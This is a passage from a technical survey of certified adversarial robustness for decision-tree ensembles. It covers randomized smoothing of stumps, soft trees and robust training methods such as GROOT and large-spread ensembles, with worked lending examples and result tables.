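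Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993$, which certifies about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same class.

Stump ensembles avoid this because their scores split by feature. Horváth and colleagues first group the stumps by feature, as the exact $\ell_\infty$ method does. The noise on different features is independent, so the features' contributions to the score are independent too. Their algorithm then has four steps:

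1. Round every leaf value to a whole number of hundredths, so that the total can take only a limited number of values.
2. For each feature $i$ and each interval $j$ between neighbouring thresholds, compute the probability $q_{ij}$ that the noisy feature lands there. For Gaussian noise this is a difference of two values of $\Phi$.
3. Let $P_i(t)$ be the probability that the first $i$ features contribute a total of $t$. Start with $P_0(0)=1$ and add one feature at a time, where $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $i$ in interval $j$:

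$$P_i(t) = \sum_j q_{ij}\,P_{i-1}(t-c_{ij}) .$$

4. Add up the probabilities of all totals that give the predicted class. The result is $p$.

In the three-stump vote, the first feature contributes two positive votes with probability 0.788, one with 0.157 and none with 0.055. The second contributes one with probability 0.788 and none with 0.212. Combining them gives the distribution of the total:

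| Positive votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.012 | 0.076 | 0.291 | 0.621 |

The last two entries add up to 0.912, as before. The grouping is necessary because both stumps on $x_1$ receive the same noise. Treating all three stumps as independent would give $p\approx0.937$ and a radius of 0.382. That exceeds the smoothed vote's radius of 0.347, so the certificate would be false.

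With 500 stumps, the table has at most 50,001 possible totals, while the stumps can cut the space into up to $2^{500}$ cells. Horváth and colleagues evaluated about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps in roughly 1.2 seconds. For telling a handwritten 1 from a 5, exact evaluation increased the average certified radius by 33.1 percent over sampling with 100,000 copies. The certificates are deterministic, apart from floating-point error, and apply to the ensemble with rounded leaf values.

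Rounding to hundredths hardly changed the results, but very coarse rounding can ruin a model. With only two levels on breast-cancer data, the model predicted a single class, which raised its average certified radius in $\ell_2$ to 20.7. Its accuracy was 65.0 percent at every radius in the comparison, while the model rounded to hundredths had 93.3 percent accuracy without perturbation.

### How far the method extends to trees

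A single tree of any depth also allows exact evaluation. The probability that a noisy input reaches a leaf is the product, over the features, of the probabilities of landing in the sides of the leaf's box:

$$\prod_i \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i-x_i}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_i-x_i}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

(The published formula has $\Phi^{-1}$ in place of $\Phi$, evidently a misprint.) The gain is small for a single tree because its exact radius can already be computed in linear time. The method extends to several trees if no two of them use the same feature, since their outputs are then independent.

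Ordinary forests and boosted ensembles violate this condition, and for them computing $p$ exactly is NP-hard. Kantchelian and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a tree ensemble that assigns the positive class to some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Gaussian noise reaches every cell with positive probability, so the probability of the positive class is also above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Horváth and colleagues consider the restriction to stumps unimportant in practice because earlier tree ensembles were less robust than stump ensembles. But anyone who already depends on deep boosted trees would still have to retrain with stumps or go back to sampling.

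### Other noise for other norms

Gaussian noise suits $\ell_2$. For $\ell_1$, one can add noise uniform on $[-\lambda,\lambda]$ to each feature. The noisy copies fill a cube with side length $2\lambda$. Moving the input by $\delta$ shifts the cube, and the share of the old cube outside the new one is at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. So $p$ has Lipschitz constant $1/(2\lambda)$ in $\ell_1$, and the certified radius is $2\lambda(p-\tfrac12)$, which can't exceed $\lambda$.

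*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives this radius and its $\ell_\infty$ counterpart, $2\lambda\bigl(1-(1.5-p)^{1/d}\bigr)$ for $d$ features. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is weak when there are many features. With 784 pixels, it is at most $0.0018\lambda$. Stumps need smoothing mainly in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ anyway, because exact verification is NP-complete in those norms.

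### Verified accuracy

Smoothing an existing ensemble is rarely enough. On breast-cancer data with $\sigma=1$, Horváth and colleagues found that stumps trained on the original data were 26.3 percent accurate after smoothing. Their training method counts each training point on both sides of a candidate threshold, weighted by the probability that noise moves it to that side. Each leaf returns the weighted share of class 1. This method raised the smoothed accuracy to 100.0 percent, and the verified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 was 86.1 percent. Training on randomly drawn noisy copies gave a verified accuracy of 75.2 percent at the same radius.

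They then used boosting to concentrate on inputs that the ensemble did not yet certify. The table compares the boosted ensembles with the earlier results of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, who certified unsmoothed stumps. All entries are verified accuracies in percent, with features scaled to $[0,1]$:

| Dataset | $\ell_1$ radius | Unsmoothed | Smoothed | $\ell_2$ radius | Unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
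| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 64.2 | 83.9 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 82.5 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 0.05 | not reported | 71.4 |
| Shoe images | 0.5 | 67.8 | 84.2 | 0.4 | 51.5 | 84.5 |
| Digits, 1 against 5 | 1.0 | 83.8 | 98.1 | 0.8 | 63.4 | 96.3 |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 1.0 | 66.5 | 94.1 | 0.8 | 23.0 | 89.6 |

These were the best results for tree-based models in 2022, according to Horváth and colleagues. The comparison covers training as well as the certificates. For 20 stumps in $\ell_1$, the bound that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used was almost as good as the exact program, so most of the gap in $\ell_1$ probably comes from the models.

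The breast-cancer figures also look less impressive next to a constant classifier. The ensemble trained on the original data collapsed under noise to a verified accuracy of 25.5 percent at every positive radius tested, which suggests that one class makes up about a quarter of the test set. A classifier that always returned the other class would then have a verified accuracy of about 74.5 percent at any radius. The unsmoothed stumps fall short of that, and the smoothed ones exceed it by 8 or 9 points.

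When the $\ell_1$ models were trained at $\lambda=2$ to tell a 2 from a 6, every threshold that training chose was below $-1$ or above 1.9. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no actual image can cross any of these thresholds, and the unsmoothed ensemble gives every image the same class. With noise, pixels can cross the thresholds, and how often they do depends on their original values. For example, a black pixel with value 0 never exceeds a threshold of 2, while a white pixel with value 1 exceeds it in a quarter of the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on such images, even though the unsmoothed ensemble can't tell them apart.

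### Numerical and categorical features together

Gaussian noise makes no sense for a category such as type of employment, so Horváth and colleagues add noise only to the numerical features and assume the worst case for the categorical ones. Each categorical feature contributes one value per category to the score, so the $\ell_0$ method for stumps can find the largest drop in the predicted class's score that an attacker can cause by changing $r_0$ of these features. Shifting the score's distribution by that amount gives the new $p$, which determines a radius for simultaneous changes to the numerical features.

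Suppose we add a fourth vote, based on the applicant's type of employment, to the three stumps and require at least three positive votes out of four for approval. The fourth vote is currently positive, so two positive stumps are enough, and the radius is still 0.338. If an opponent can also falsify the type of employment, all three stumps must be positive. The probability of that is 0.621, which reduces the radius to 0.077.

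Horváth and colleagues tested the method on census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They report verified accuracy averaged over the two classes, in percent, with numerical features measured in standard deviations:

| Model and permitted changes | $\ell_2$ radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 74.9 | 42.4 | 14.5 |
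| Both kinds, no category changed | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| Both kinds, one category changed | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
| Both kinds, two categories changed | 51.4 | 37.5 | 21.5 |

Categorical features make the model much more stable against numerical changes if nobody falsifies the categories. But a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50 percent on this measure at every radius. With one category changed, the model beats that score at a radius of 0.5 but not at 1.0.

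### Counting changed features

Lee and colleagues smooth with discrete noise, which gives certificates in $\ell_0$. Each binary feature keeps its value with probability $\alpha$ and flips with probability $\beta = 1-\alpha$. As with Gaussian noise, a generic certificate then follows from $p$ alone. With $\alpha=0.8$, the class does not change when any one feature is changed if $p$ exceeds 0.875, or when any two are changed if $p$ exceeds about 0.969.

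For certain trees they compute the exact worst case instead. The tree must have binary features and outputs, and it may use each feature at most once anywhere. Let $V$ be the probability that a noisy input at some node ends in class 1. If the input goes right at that node, then

$$V = \alpha\,V_{\text{right}} + \beta\,V_{\text{left}},$$

and changing the node's feature swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To find the lowest $V$ after at most $r$ changes, the algorithm tries both options at each node, with and without changing its feature, and every way of dividing the remaining changes between the two subtrees. It starts at the leaves and works up to the root. This is exact because the subtrees share no features. If the same feature occurred in both, one change would affect both at once, and the algorithm would count it twice.

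Using the tree's structure can give a much stronger guarantee than the generic certificate. Suppose a complete tree has five levels of tests on 31 different features, and every test on the lowest level currently favours class 1. With $\alpha=0.8$, each of those tests returns class 1 with probability 0.8, so $p=0.8$ at the root. Changing a feature higher up has no effect, since both subtrees have the same probability of returning class 1. The worst single change is to the lowest test on the input's own path, which noisy copies reach with probability $0.8^4\approx0.41$. It lowers $p$ by $0.41\times0.6$, to about 0.55, so the smoothed tree still predicts class 1 after any one change. The generic certificate guarantees a probability of only 0.2 after one change.

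Lee and colleagues tested the method on molecules, each described by 1,024 binary features that record which chemical substructures are present. The exact worst-case probability was on average 0.358 better than the generic one for one changed feature, and 0.402 better for two. In an ordinary tree, changing one feature could always push the predicted probability to the wrong extreme. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive molecule scores higher than a random negative one, so the results aren't comparable with verified accuracies. The smoothed tree kept a higher AUC under attack throughout, even though the attack on the ordinary tree was a greedy search that may have missed worse changes.

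The restriction on features is severe for ordinary tabular data. A tree under this rule couldn't test income at both 20,000 and 30,000 euros. Turning each test into a binary feature wouldn't help, because an attacker who changes the income can change both features together.

### Soft trees

Another way to remove the jumps is to make each split gradual. In a soft tree, or fuzzy tree, a node that tests feature $i$ sends a share $g((x_i-b)/\tau)$ of the input to the right and the rest to the left. The function $g$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets the width of the transition. The output is the sum of all leaf values, each weighted by the share of the input that reaches it.

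With the logistic function for $g$, the slope of a split is at most $1/(4\tau)$. When a feature changes, each node that tests it contributes the share that reaches the node, times the slope of the split, times the difference between its two subtrees. The shares on one level of the tree add up to at most 1, and two subtrees differ by at most $W$, the range of the leaf values. A tree with $D$ levels of tests therefore satisfies

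$$L \le \frac{D\,W}{4\tau}$$

in $\ell_\infty$, and hence also in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$.

For the lending tree with leaf values $\pm1$, this gives $L\le1/\tau$. Take the applicant with a rescaled income of 0.6 and a debt share of 0.2, whose exact radius under the ordinary tree is 0.2:

| $\tau$ | Margin | Bound on $L$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.000 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.742 | 10 | 0.074 |
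| 0.2 | 0.323 | 5 | 0.065 |

The bound certifies a radius of at most about 0.08 here, whatever the value of $\tau$. The soft tree's actual $\ell_\infty$ radius is larger, about 0.19 at $\tau=0.1$. The bound is loose because it assumes that every split has its steepest slope at the same input.

Gaussian smoothing gives a better bound for some soft trees. If $g$ is $\Phi$, with $\tau=\sigma$, and no path tests the same feature twice, the soft tree's output is exactly the average of the ordinary tree's output over Gaussian noise. For leaf values 0 and 1, the $\ell_2$ radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ then applies at any tree depth. When a path tests a feature twice, the soft tree differs from this average because it in effect uses new noise at every node.

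In a soft tree, every leaf contributes to every decision, so there is no longer a single path from root to leaf that lets the lender tell an applicant that her debt share alone was too high. Smoothing also blurs rules that should be sharp, such as a legal minimum income. Turning the splits back into hard thresholds after training restores the single-path explanation but invalidates the certificate.

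### Distance along the branches

Another option is to keep the jumps and change the metric. Mahler (2026), in *Kernel of Partition Paths*, measures the distance between two inputs by the route through the tree between their leaves. Each internal node has a weight, for example the amount by which its split reduces impurity, and leaves have weight zero. The path distance is the sum of the weights on the route. For a forest, the normalised distance $\delta$ is the sum of the path distances over all trees, divided by the total weight of all nodes.

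Mahler then gives every node a coordinate, which is positive if the input passes through the node and zero otherwise. With suitable scaling, the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x')$ is exactly $\delta(x,x')$. A linear model $g(x)=b+w\cdot\psi(x)$ on these coordinates therefore satisfies, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le \|w\|_2\,\sqrt{\delta(x,x')} .$$

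This is a Lipschitz bound in the distance $\sqrt\delta$. The class stays the same as long as $\delta(x,x') < \bigl(|g(x)|/\|w\|_2\bigr)^2$. The model $g$ is still piecewise-constant in the original features, but the new distance between two inputs on opposite sides of a threshold is positive, however close their features are.

Suppose the lending tree's income test has weight 0.3 and its debt test 0.1. The route from the "approve" leaf to the leaf for refusals based on debt passes only the debt test, so $\delta=0.1/0.4=0.25$. The route to the leaf for refusals based on income passes both tests, so $\delta=1$. If $g$ is $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal, the score changes by 2 over a distance of $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$, so $\|w\|_2$ is at least 4. The certified path distance for an approved applicant is then at most $1/16$.

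That number is the same for everyone in the "approve" leaf, because the metric measures how differently the tree sorts two people, not how much their data differ. Two approved applicants with the same debt share who earn 30,001 and 90,000 euros are at path distance zero from each other and have the same certificate. But the one earning 30,001 euros is at the maximum distance of 1 from someone who earns 29,999 euros.

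Mahler states that the guarantee doesn't cover perturbations of the raw input, and that it applies to the refitted linear model, not to the forest that supplied the nodes. It may still help show how much of the forest's structure a prediction depends on. But a fraudster's budget is in euros, and converting the certificate into euros means finding the smallest input change that pushes $\delta$ past the certified value. Since $\delta(x,\cdot)$ is a sum of piecewise-constant functions, one for each tree, finding that change is again the ensemble verification problem.

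## Training trees that keep thresholds away from the data

No verifier can certify a larger radius than the model has, and ordinary tree ensembles often have very small ones. The radius is determined by the thresholds, which are set during training, so changing the training is the most direct way to get larger certificates. Horváth and colleagues did this for smoothed stumps, and the methods below do it for trees that remain piecewise constant.

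### Four applicants on a line

Suppose a lender trains a stump on four past applicants whose incomes, rescaled to $[0,1]$, were 0.20, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.62. The first two defaulted and the other two repaid. An ordinary algorithm tries the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring incomes and scores it, for example by information gain. The gain here is 1 bit if the split separates the two classes perfectly, and 0 if both sides have the same mixture of classes as the full set.

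The threshold 0.475 separates the classes perfectly, so ordinary training selects it. Two of the four applicants are only 0.025 from it. Neither the gain nor Gini impurity depends on this distance.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace this score with its worst case. They imagine an opponent who may move every training point by up to $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$ before the algorithm computes the score $S$ of a split on feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$:

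$$RS(j,\eta) \;=\; \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ for all } i} S(j,\eta;\,x_1',\dots,x_n') .$$

The algorithm then picks the split with the highest $RS$. Only points whose feature $j$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can change sides, so the opponent's choice comes down to which side each of these points falls on. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the three candidates score as follows:

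| Threshold | Applicants within 0.1 | Ordinary gain | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325 | none | 0.31 | **0.31** |
| 0.475 | 0.45 and 0.50 | **1.00** | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 and 0.62 | 0.31 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.475, the opponent swaps the two middle applicants, leaving one applicant of each class on each side. At 0.56, the opponent moves the last applicant to the left, putting all four on the same side. The threshold at 0.325 therefore has the best robust score. The new stump wrongly approves the applicant at 0.45, so it classifies three of the four applicants correctly instead of all four. But those three predictions stay correct under any change of up to 0.1, compared with only two for the threshold at 0.475.

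No classifier of any kind could do better on these four. The applicants at 0.45 and 0.50 can both move to 0.475, and whatever class the model assigns there is wrong for one of them. In general, no classifier can be robustly correct on two training points of different classes that lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other.

With several features, a robust score can also change which feature the tree tests. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a horizontal split classifies ten points with 80 percent accuracy, but an opponent can push all ten across it. A vertical split is only 70 percent accurate but keeps that accuracy under every permitted change.

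### Making the robust score fast enough

If 50 points lie near a threshold, there are $2^{50}$ ways to assign them to the two sides, and the algorithm has to find the worst one for every candidate threshold at every node. Chen and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard in general, so they approximate it. Information gain is zero when the same share of each class falls to the left, so their procedure moves points to make the two shares as close as possible.

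In boosting, each training point contributes its own loss-derived values to the score, so counting the points in each class isn't enough. The algorithm instead compares four cases: no point moves, all points near the threshold go left, all go right, or all switch sides. It keeps the lowest of the four scores. This takes constant time per candidate split, but another arrangement of the points may score even lower. Training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and a verifier still has to certify the finished ensemble.

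Chen and colleagues measured the results with the exact integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. The radii in the table are $\ell_\infty$ averages over correctly classified test inputs:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Radius, ordinary | Radius, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
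| Digits, 2 against 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The average radius grew fivefold on the digits, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the RNA data it grew by about 60 percent, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Training at a given $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee a radius of $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues trained the RNA model at $\varepsilon=0.2$, but its average radius was only 0.054. Three of the four robust ensembles also had deeper trees than the ordinary ones, because they sometimes needed the extra depth to keep accuracy comparable.

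An older approach is to attack the model during training and add the successful attacks to the data. Kantchelian and colleagues did this for boosted trees, adding new adversarial examples in every round. Their model became more robust in $\ell_0$ but less robust in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because boosting never revises earlier trees, so the first trees, which trained on few or no adversarial examples, remain in the ensemble as weak points. A robust split score, by contrast, applies from the first tree on.

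### Minimising the worst-case loss

Andriushchenko and Hein train against the loss of the whole ensemble instead of scoring each split by itself. For a training point $x$ with label $y$, they minimise the largest loss that a perturbation can cause. The loss $L$ decreases as the score on the correct side grows, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(y\,F(x+\delta)\bigr) \;=\; L\Bigl(\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,F(x+\delta)\Bigr).$$

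For stumps, their exact verifier computes the minimum on the right-hand side one feature at a time. Adding a stump on one feature changes only that feature's part, so the algorithm can reuse the rest.

Once the threshold is fixed, finding the best leaf values is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. The score at a perturbed input is a constant plus the values of the leaves that input reaches, so it is linear in those values. A convex loss of this score is therefore convex in the leaf values, and it remains convex after taking the maximum over perturbations and summing over training points. The loss isn't convex in the threshold, so the algorithm tries thresholds just beyond $\varepsilon$ on either side of each training point. Between these positions, the same training points can be pushed across the threshold, so the loss doesn't change.

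The four applicants show how this works with the exponential loss. Let $a$ be the value of the left leaf and $c$ the value of the right one, with $a\le c$. For every threshold between 0.3 and 0.4, the worst-case loss is

$$e^{a} + e^{c} + 2e^{-c}.$$

The first two terms come from the applicants who defaulted and the last from the two who repaid. The loss approaches its lower limit of $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ as $a$ falls, with $c=\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$. With the threshold at 0.475, the loss is $e^a+e^{-a}+e^c+e^{-c}$, which has a minimum of 4 at $a=c=0$, where the stump ignores income. Thresholds outside the range from 0.3 to 0.4 do no better. The algorithm then picks 0.35, the middle of the best range. The applicants at 0.20 and 0.50 are each 0.15 from this threshold, whereas the closest correctly classified applicant is 0.125 from the threshold at 0.325.

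For deeper trees, computing the worst case exactly is too slow, so Andriushchenko and Hein minimise an upper bound on the loss. The bound comes from their per-tree verifier, which adds up the worst leaf value from each tree. They still grow each tree greedily, and a training point follows every branch it could reach within $\varepsilon$. They then prune each new tree so that adding it lowers the bound. The time per update grows with the square of the number of training points, whereas XGBoost, a standard boosting program, takes time roughly proportional to that number.

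The table compares boosted trees of depth 4. Each entry gives the ordinary test error and then the robust test error, which is the share of inputs that are wrong already or that some permitted perturbation makes wrong. All robust errors are exact:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary training | Robust splits (Chen and colleagues) | Robust loss (Andriushchenko and Hein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0% | 0.7 / 13.1% | 0.7 / 6.6% |
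| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2% | 22.1 / 40.3% | 27.3 / 35.7% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6% | 10.2 / 24.2% | 6.9 / 21.3% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6% | 0.5 / 6.9% | 0.7 / 3.8% |
| Sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8% | 3.1 / 13.2% | 3.6 / 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, 100 km/h against roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 / 6.0% | 1.5 / 9.7% | 2.6 / 4.7% |

On the traffic signs, training with robust splits produced a less robust model than ordinary training did, which can happen when a method has no guarantee. On the digits, training on adversarial examples gave a robust error of 15.1 percent, about four times the error from training with the robust loss. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound may leave the true worst case high.

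More than 80 percent of the pixels in the digit images are either 0 or 1. Ordinary training placed many thresholds very close to those values, so a tiny change in brightness can move a pixel across a threshold. Robust training at $\varepsilon=0.3$ placed almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

Training against the per-tree bound also makes the bound tighter. For the ordinary digit model, the bound was 100 percent and the exact robust error was 89.6 percent. For the robust model, the bound was 4.1 percent and the exact robust error was 3.8 percent. With stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein could compare training on the bound with training on the exact loss. Training on the bound produced about equally robust models in a quarter of the time.

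In 2019, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees had robust test errors of at most 12.5 percent on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, 23.2 percent on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) at 0.1, and 74.7 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their ordinary errors were 2.7, 14.2 and 58.5 percent. The best certified convolutional network in the comparison had robust errors of 8.1 percent on MNIST and 68.0 percent on CIFAR-10, so the trees came fairly close even though each test in a tree uses only one pixel. The trees are still poor photo classifiers, given their ordinary error on CIFAR-10, and Andriushchenko and Hein recommend their method mainly for tabular data.

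### Faster, optimal and relabelled trees

GROOT, one of three further methods by Vos and Verwer, grows trees greedily using a robust version of Gini impurity. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* describes GROOT as finding the best worst-case split at each node in constant time per candidate threshold. This makes it fast enough for random forests.

Choosing the best split at each node doesn't always produce the best tree, so their second method, ROCT, chooses all splits and leaf labels together, using an integer-programming or logic solver. Training for robustness normally contains one optimisation inside another, since the trainer minimises the error that an attacker maximises. If the error is a count of misclassified points, the inner problem disappears, because a training point is robustly correct exactly when every leaf an attacker can move it to has the right label.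 A solver can handle that condition directly, but its running time limits ROCT to small trees.

Their third method relabels the leaves of a finished tree without changing its splits. Suppose a tree splits the four applicants at 0.325 and 0.475 and refuses everyone below 0.475. A change of up to 0.1 can put the applicants at 0.45 and 0.50 in either the middle or the right leaf, so neither is robustly correct. Relabeling the middle leaf as "approve" makes the applicant at 0.50 robustly correct, which raises the number of robustly correct applicants from two to three.

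In general, the best leaf labels can be found from a graph with an edge between any two training points of different classes that can reach the same leaf. At least one point on each edge must be given up, because the two can't both be robustly correct. The best labels give up the fewest points needed to remove every edge. Since every edge runs between the two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds these points in polynomial time. If edges instead join all opposite-class points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, the same calculation gives an upper limit on how many training points any classifier can get robustly correct. For the four applicants, that limit is three.

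### A comparison from 2025

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) tested eight training methods on six datasets and tuned each for both ordinary and verified accuracy. Four of the datasets show the range of results, with median accuracy before the slash and verified accuracy after it:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest with robust splits | Robust boosting |
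|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.78 |
| Malware | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| German credit | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.72 |
| Census income | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.85 |

"Robust boosting" refers to the method of Andriushchenko and Hein. On the fraud and malware data, robust training prevented most of the loss with little or no reduction in ordinary accuracy. On the other two datasets, there was hardly any loss to prevent. The perturbations were small, 0.06 for the credit data and at most 0.007 for the other three, because they were meant to reduce an ordinary forest's accuracy by only about a tenth. The ordinary fraud model lost far more than that, so this comparison may exaggerate the benefit. The study also warns that a model can look robust because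 it mostly predicts the majority class. Such a model's verified accuracy can equal its ordinary accuracy.

The methods differ more in computing time than in accuracy. On the fraud data, an ordinary forest trained in 0.3 seconds, a GROOT forest in 2.5 seconds and robust boosting in 47 minutes. But the fast robust forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, while the robustly boosted models took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. Tuning a model for verified accuracy requires verifying every version, so a method that trains quickly may still be slow to tune.

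### Keeping the trees apart

One can also train an ensemble to be easy to verify. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) do this by training ensembles to be large-spread, which means that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation size.

Suppose two trees test income, one at 0.50 and the other at 0.60, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. An applicant at 0.55 can flip the first tree by earning less or the second by earning more, but can't do both. The condition rules out such conflicts, which make ordinary ensembles hard to verify. If the second threshold is at 0.75 instead, no applicant can reach both thresholds, because the incomes within an applicant's reach span only 0.2. Each feature can then affect at most one tree, so the smallest attacks on different trees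 change different features, and an attacker can combine them.

For a majority vote among an odd number $m$ of trees, this gives an exact verifier:

1. For each tree, compute the distance $\Delta_t$ from the input to the nearest leaf that votes for the wrong class. The single-tree algorithm does this in linear time.
2. Sort the distances and keep the $(m+1)/2$ smallest, since the attacker needs a majority.
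3. Combine them into the size of the joint perturbation. In $\ell_\infty$ this is the largest of the distances, in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ their sum, and in $\ell_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares.

The prediction is robust if the result exceeds $\varepsilon$. With three trees at distances 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 and $\varepsilon=0.04$, the attacker must flip the first two. This takes a perturbation of 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.036 in $\ell_2$, so the attack succeeds in those norms. In $\ell_1$ it takes 0.05, so the prediction is robust. For an ensemble with $N$ nodes, the whole check takes $O(N+m\log m)$ time in any of these norms.

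### When the trees have unequal weight

When trees vote, each one counts equally, so the attacker should always flip the tree that needs the smallest perturbation. In a boosted ensemble, a tree that needs a larger perturbation may also lower the score more. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty of verifying a boosted ensemble depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

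In a large-spread ensemble, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at the same time. The per-tree bound of Andriushchenko and Hein is therefore exact for these ensembles, and it can be computed in linear time.

In the other norms, the attacker has to divide one perturbation budget among the trees, and choosing which trees to attack is again the knapsack problem. The large-spread condition doesn't remove this difficulty, because the hardness proof for stumps in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ uses one stump per feature, and such an ensemble always satisfies the condition. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues prove that verification is also NP-hard in $\ell_0$, where flipping one tree may require changing more features than flipping another.

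The practical solution is to divide the budget into steps, as Wang and colleagues do for stumps, and process one tree at a time. For $\ell_0$, the budget is already a small whole number, so the answer is exact. For $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, rounding the distances down to whole steps keeps the method sound but can cause false alarms.

### What the condition costs

Ordinary forests rarely satisfy the condition. In the 2023 experiments, any two trees violated it, because the same few important features appeared in most trees with nearly the same thresholds. Selecting a compatible subset of a given size is also NP-hard. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train more trees than they need and add them one at a time. They move conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts and discard a tree if the conflicts persist. In their simpler 2024 method for boosting, once a tree has used a threshold, later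 trees may not use any threshold on that feature within $2\varepsilon$ of it.

The first four rows of the table are votes of 101 trees and the last three are boosted ensembles. All figures are percentages and concern $\ell_\infty$. Where the verifier for ordinary ensembles ran out of time on some inputs, the table gives a range:

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
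|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts against dresses | 0.015 | 96 | 92 | 50–52 | 89 |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.015 | 99 | 99 | 62–72 | 94 |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94 | 85 | 81 | 82 |
| T-shirts against dresses, boosted | 0.015 | 97 | 97 | 47–89 | 88 |
| Digits, 2 against 6, boosted | 0.03 | 99 | 99 | 75–95 | 97 |
| Web spam, boosted | 0.0008 | 99 | 99 | 61–97 | 96 |

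The voting ensembles lost up to 10 points of accuracy. The boosted ensembles lost none in $\ell_\infty$ and at most 3 points in $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, probably because each new tree can make up for the restrictions on earlier ones. It isn't clear that robustness improved on the boosted web-spam model, since the ordinary ensemble's verified accuracy may be as high as 97 percent. The condition does allow a definite answer for that model. Verifying 500 messages took 4 seconds, against 2,142 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On the boosted digit models at $\varepsilon=0.03$, however, both verifiers took 3 seconds.

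The perturbations in these experiments are far smaller than those in the earlier work on robust training, partly because of the condition itself. If features run from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test the same feature when $\varepsilon=0.015$, and at most two can when $\varepsilon=0.3$, the size that Andriushchenko and Hein use for digits. Images have hundreds of pixels that can be divided among the trees, but an ensemble trained on a lender's ten features would soon run out of room for new thresholds.

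### Is the loss of accuracy worth it?

Some evidence supports the common objection that robust training makes a model less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Andriushchenko and Hein found that accuracy fell steadily as they raised $\varepsilon$, with one slight exception. Chen and colleagues report a few gains, such as a rise from 92.9 to 98.6 percent for a single tree on radar data, but that test set has only 70 inputs, so the tree classified just four more of them correctly.

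How much the loss matters depends on how often someone perturbs the inputs. If a share $q$ of them meets a worst-case perturbation, the overall error is $(1-q)$ times the ordinary error plus $q$ times the robust error. For the digits, Andriushchenko and Hein's figures give

$$0.4 + 89.2\,q \quad\text{for ordinary trees and}\quad 0.7+3.1\,q \quad\text{for robust ones,}$$

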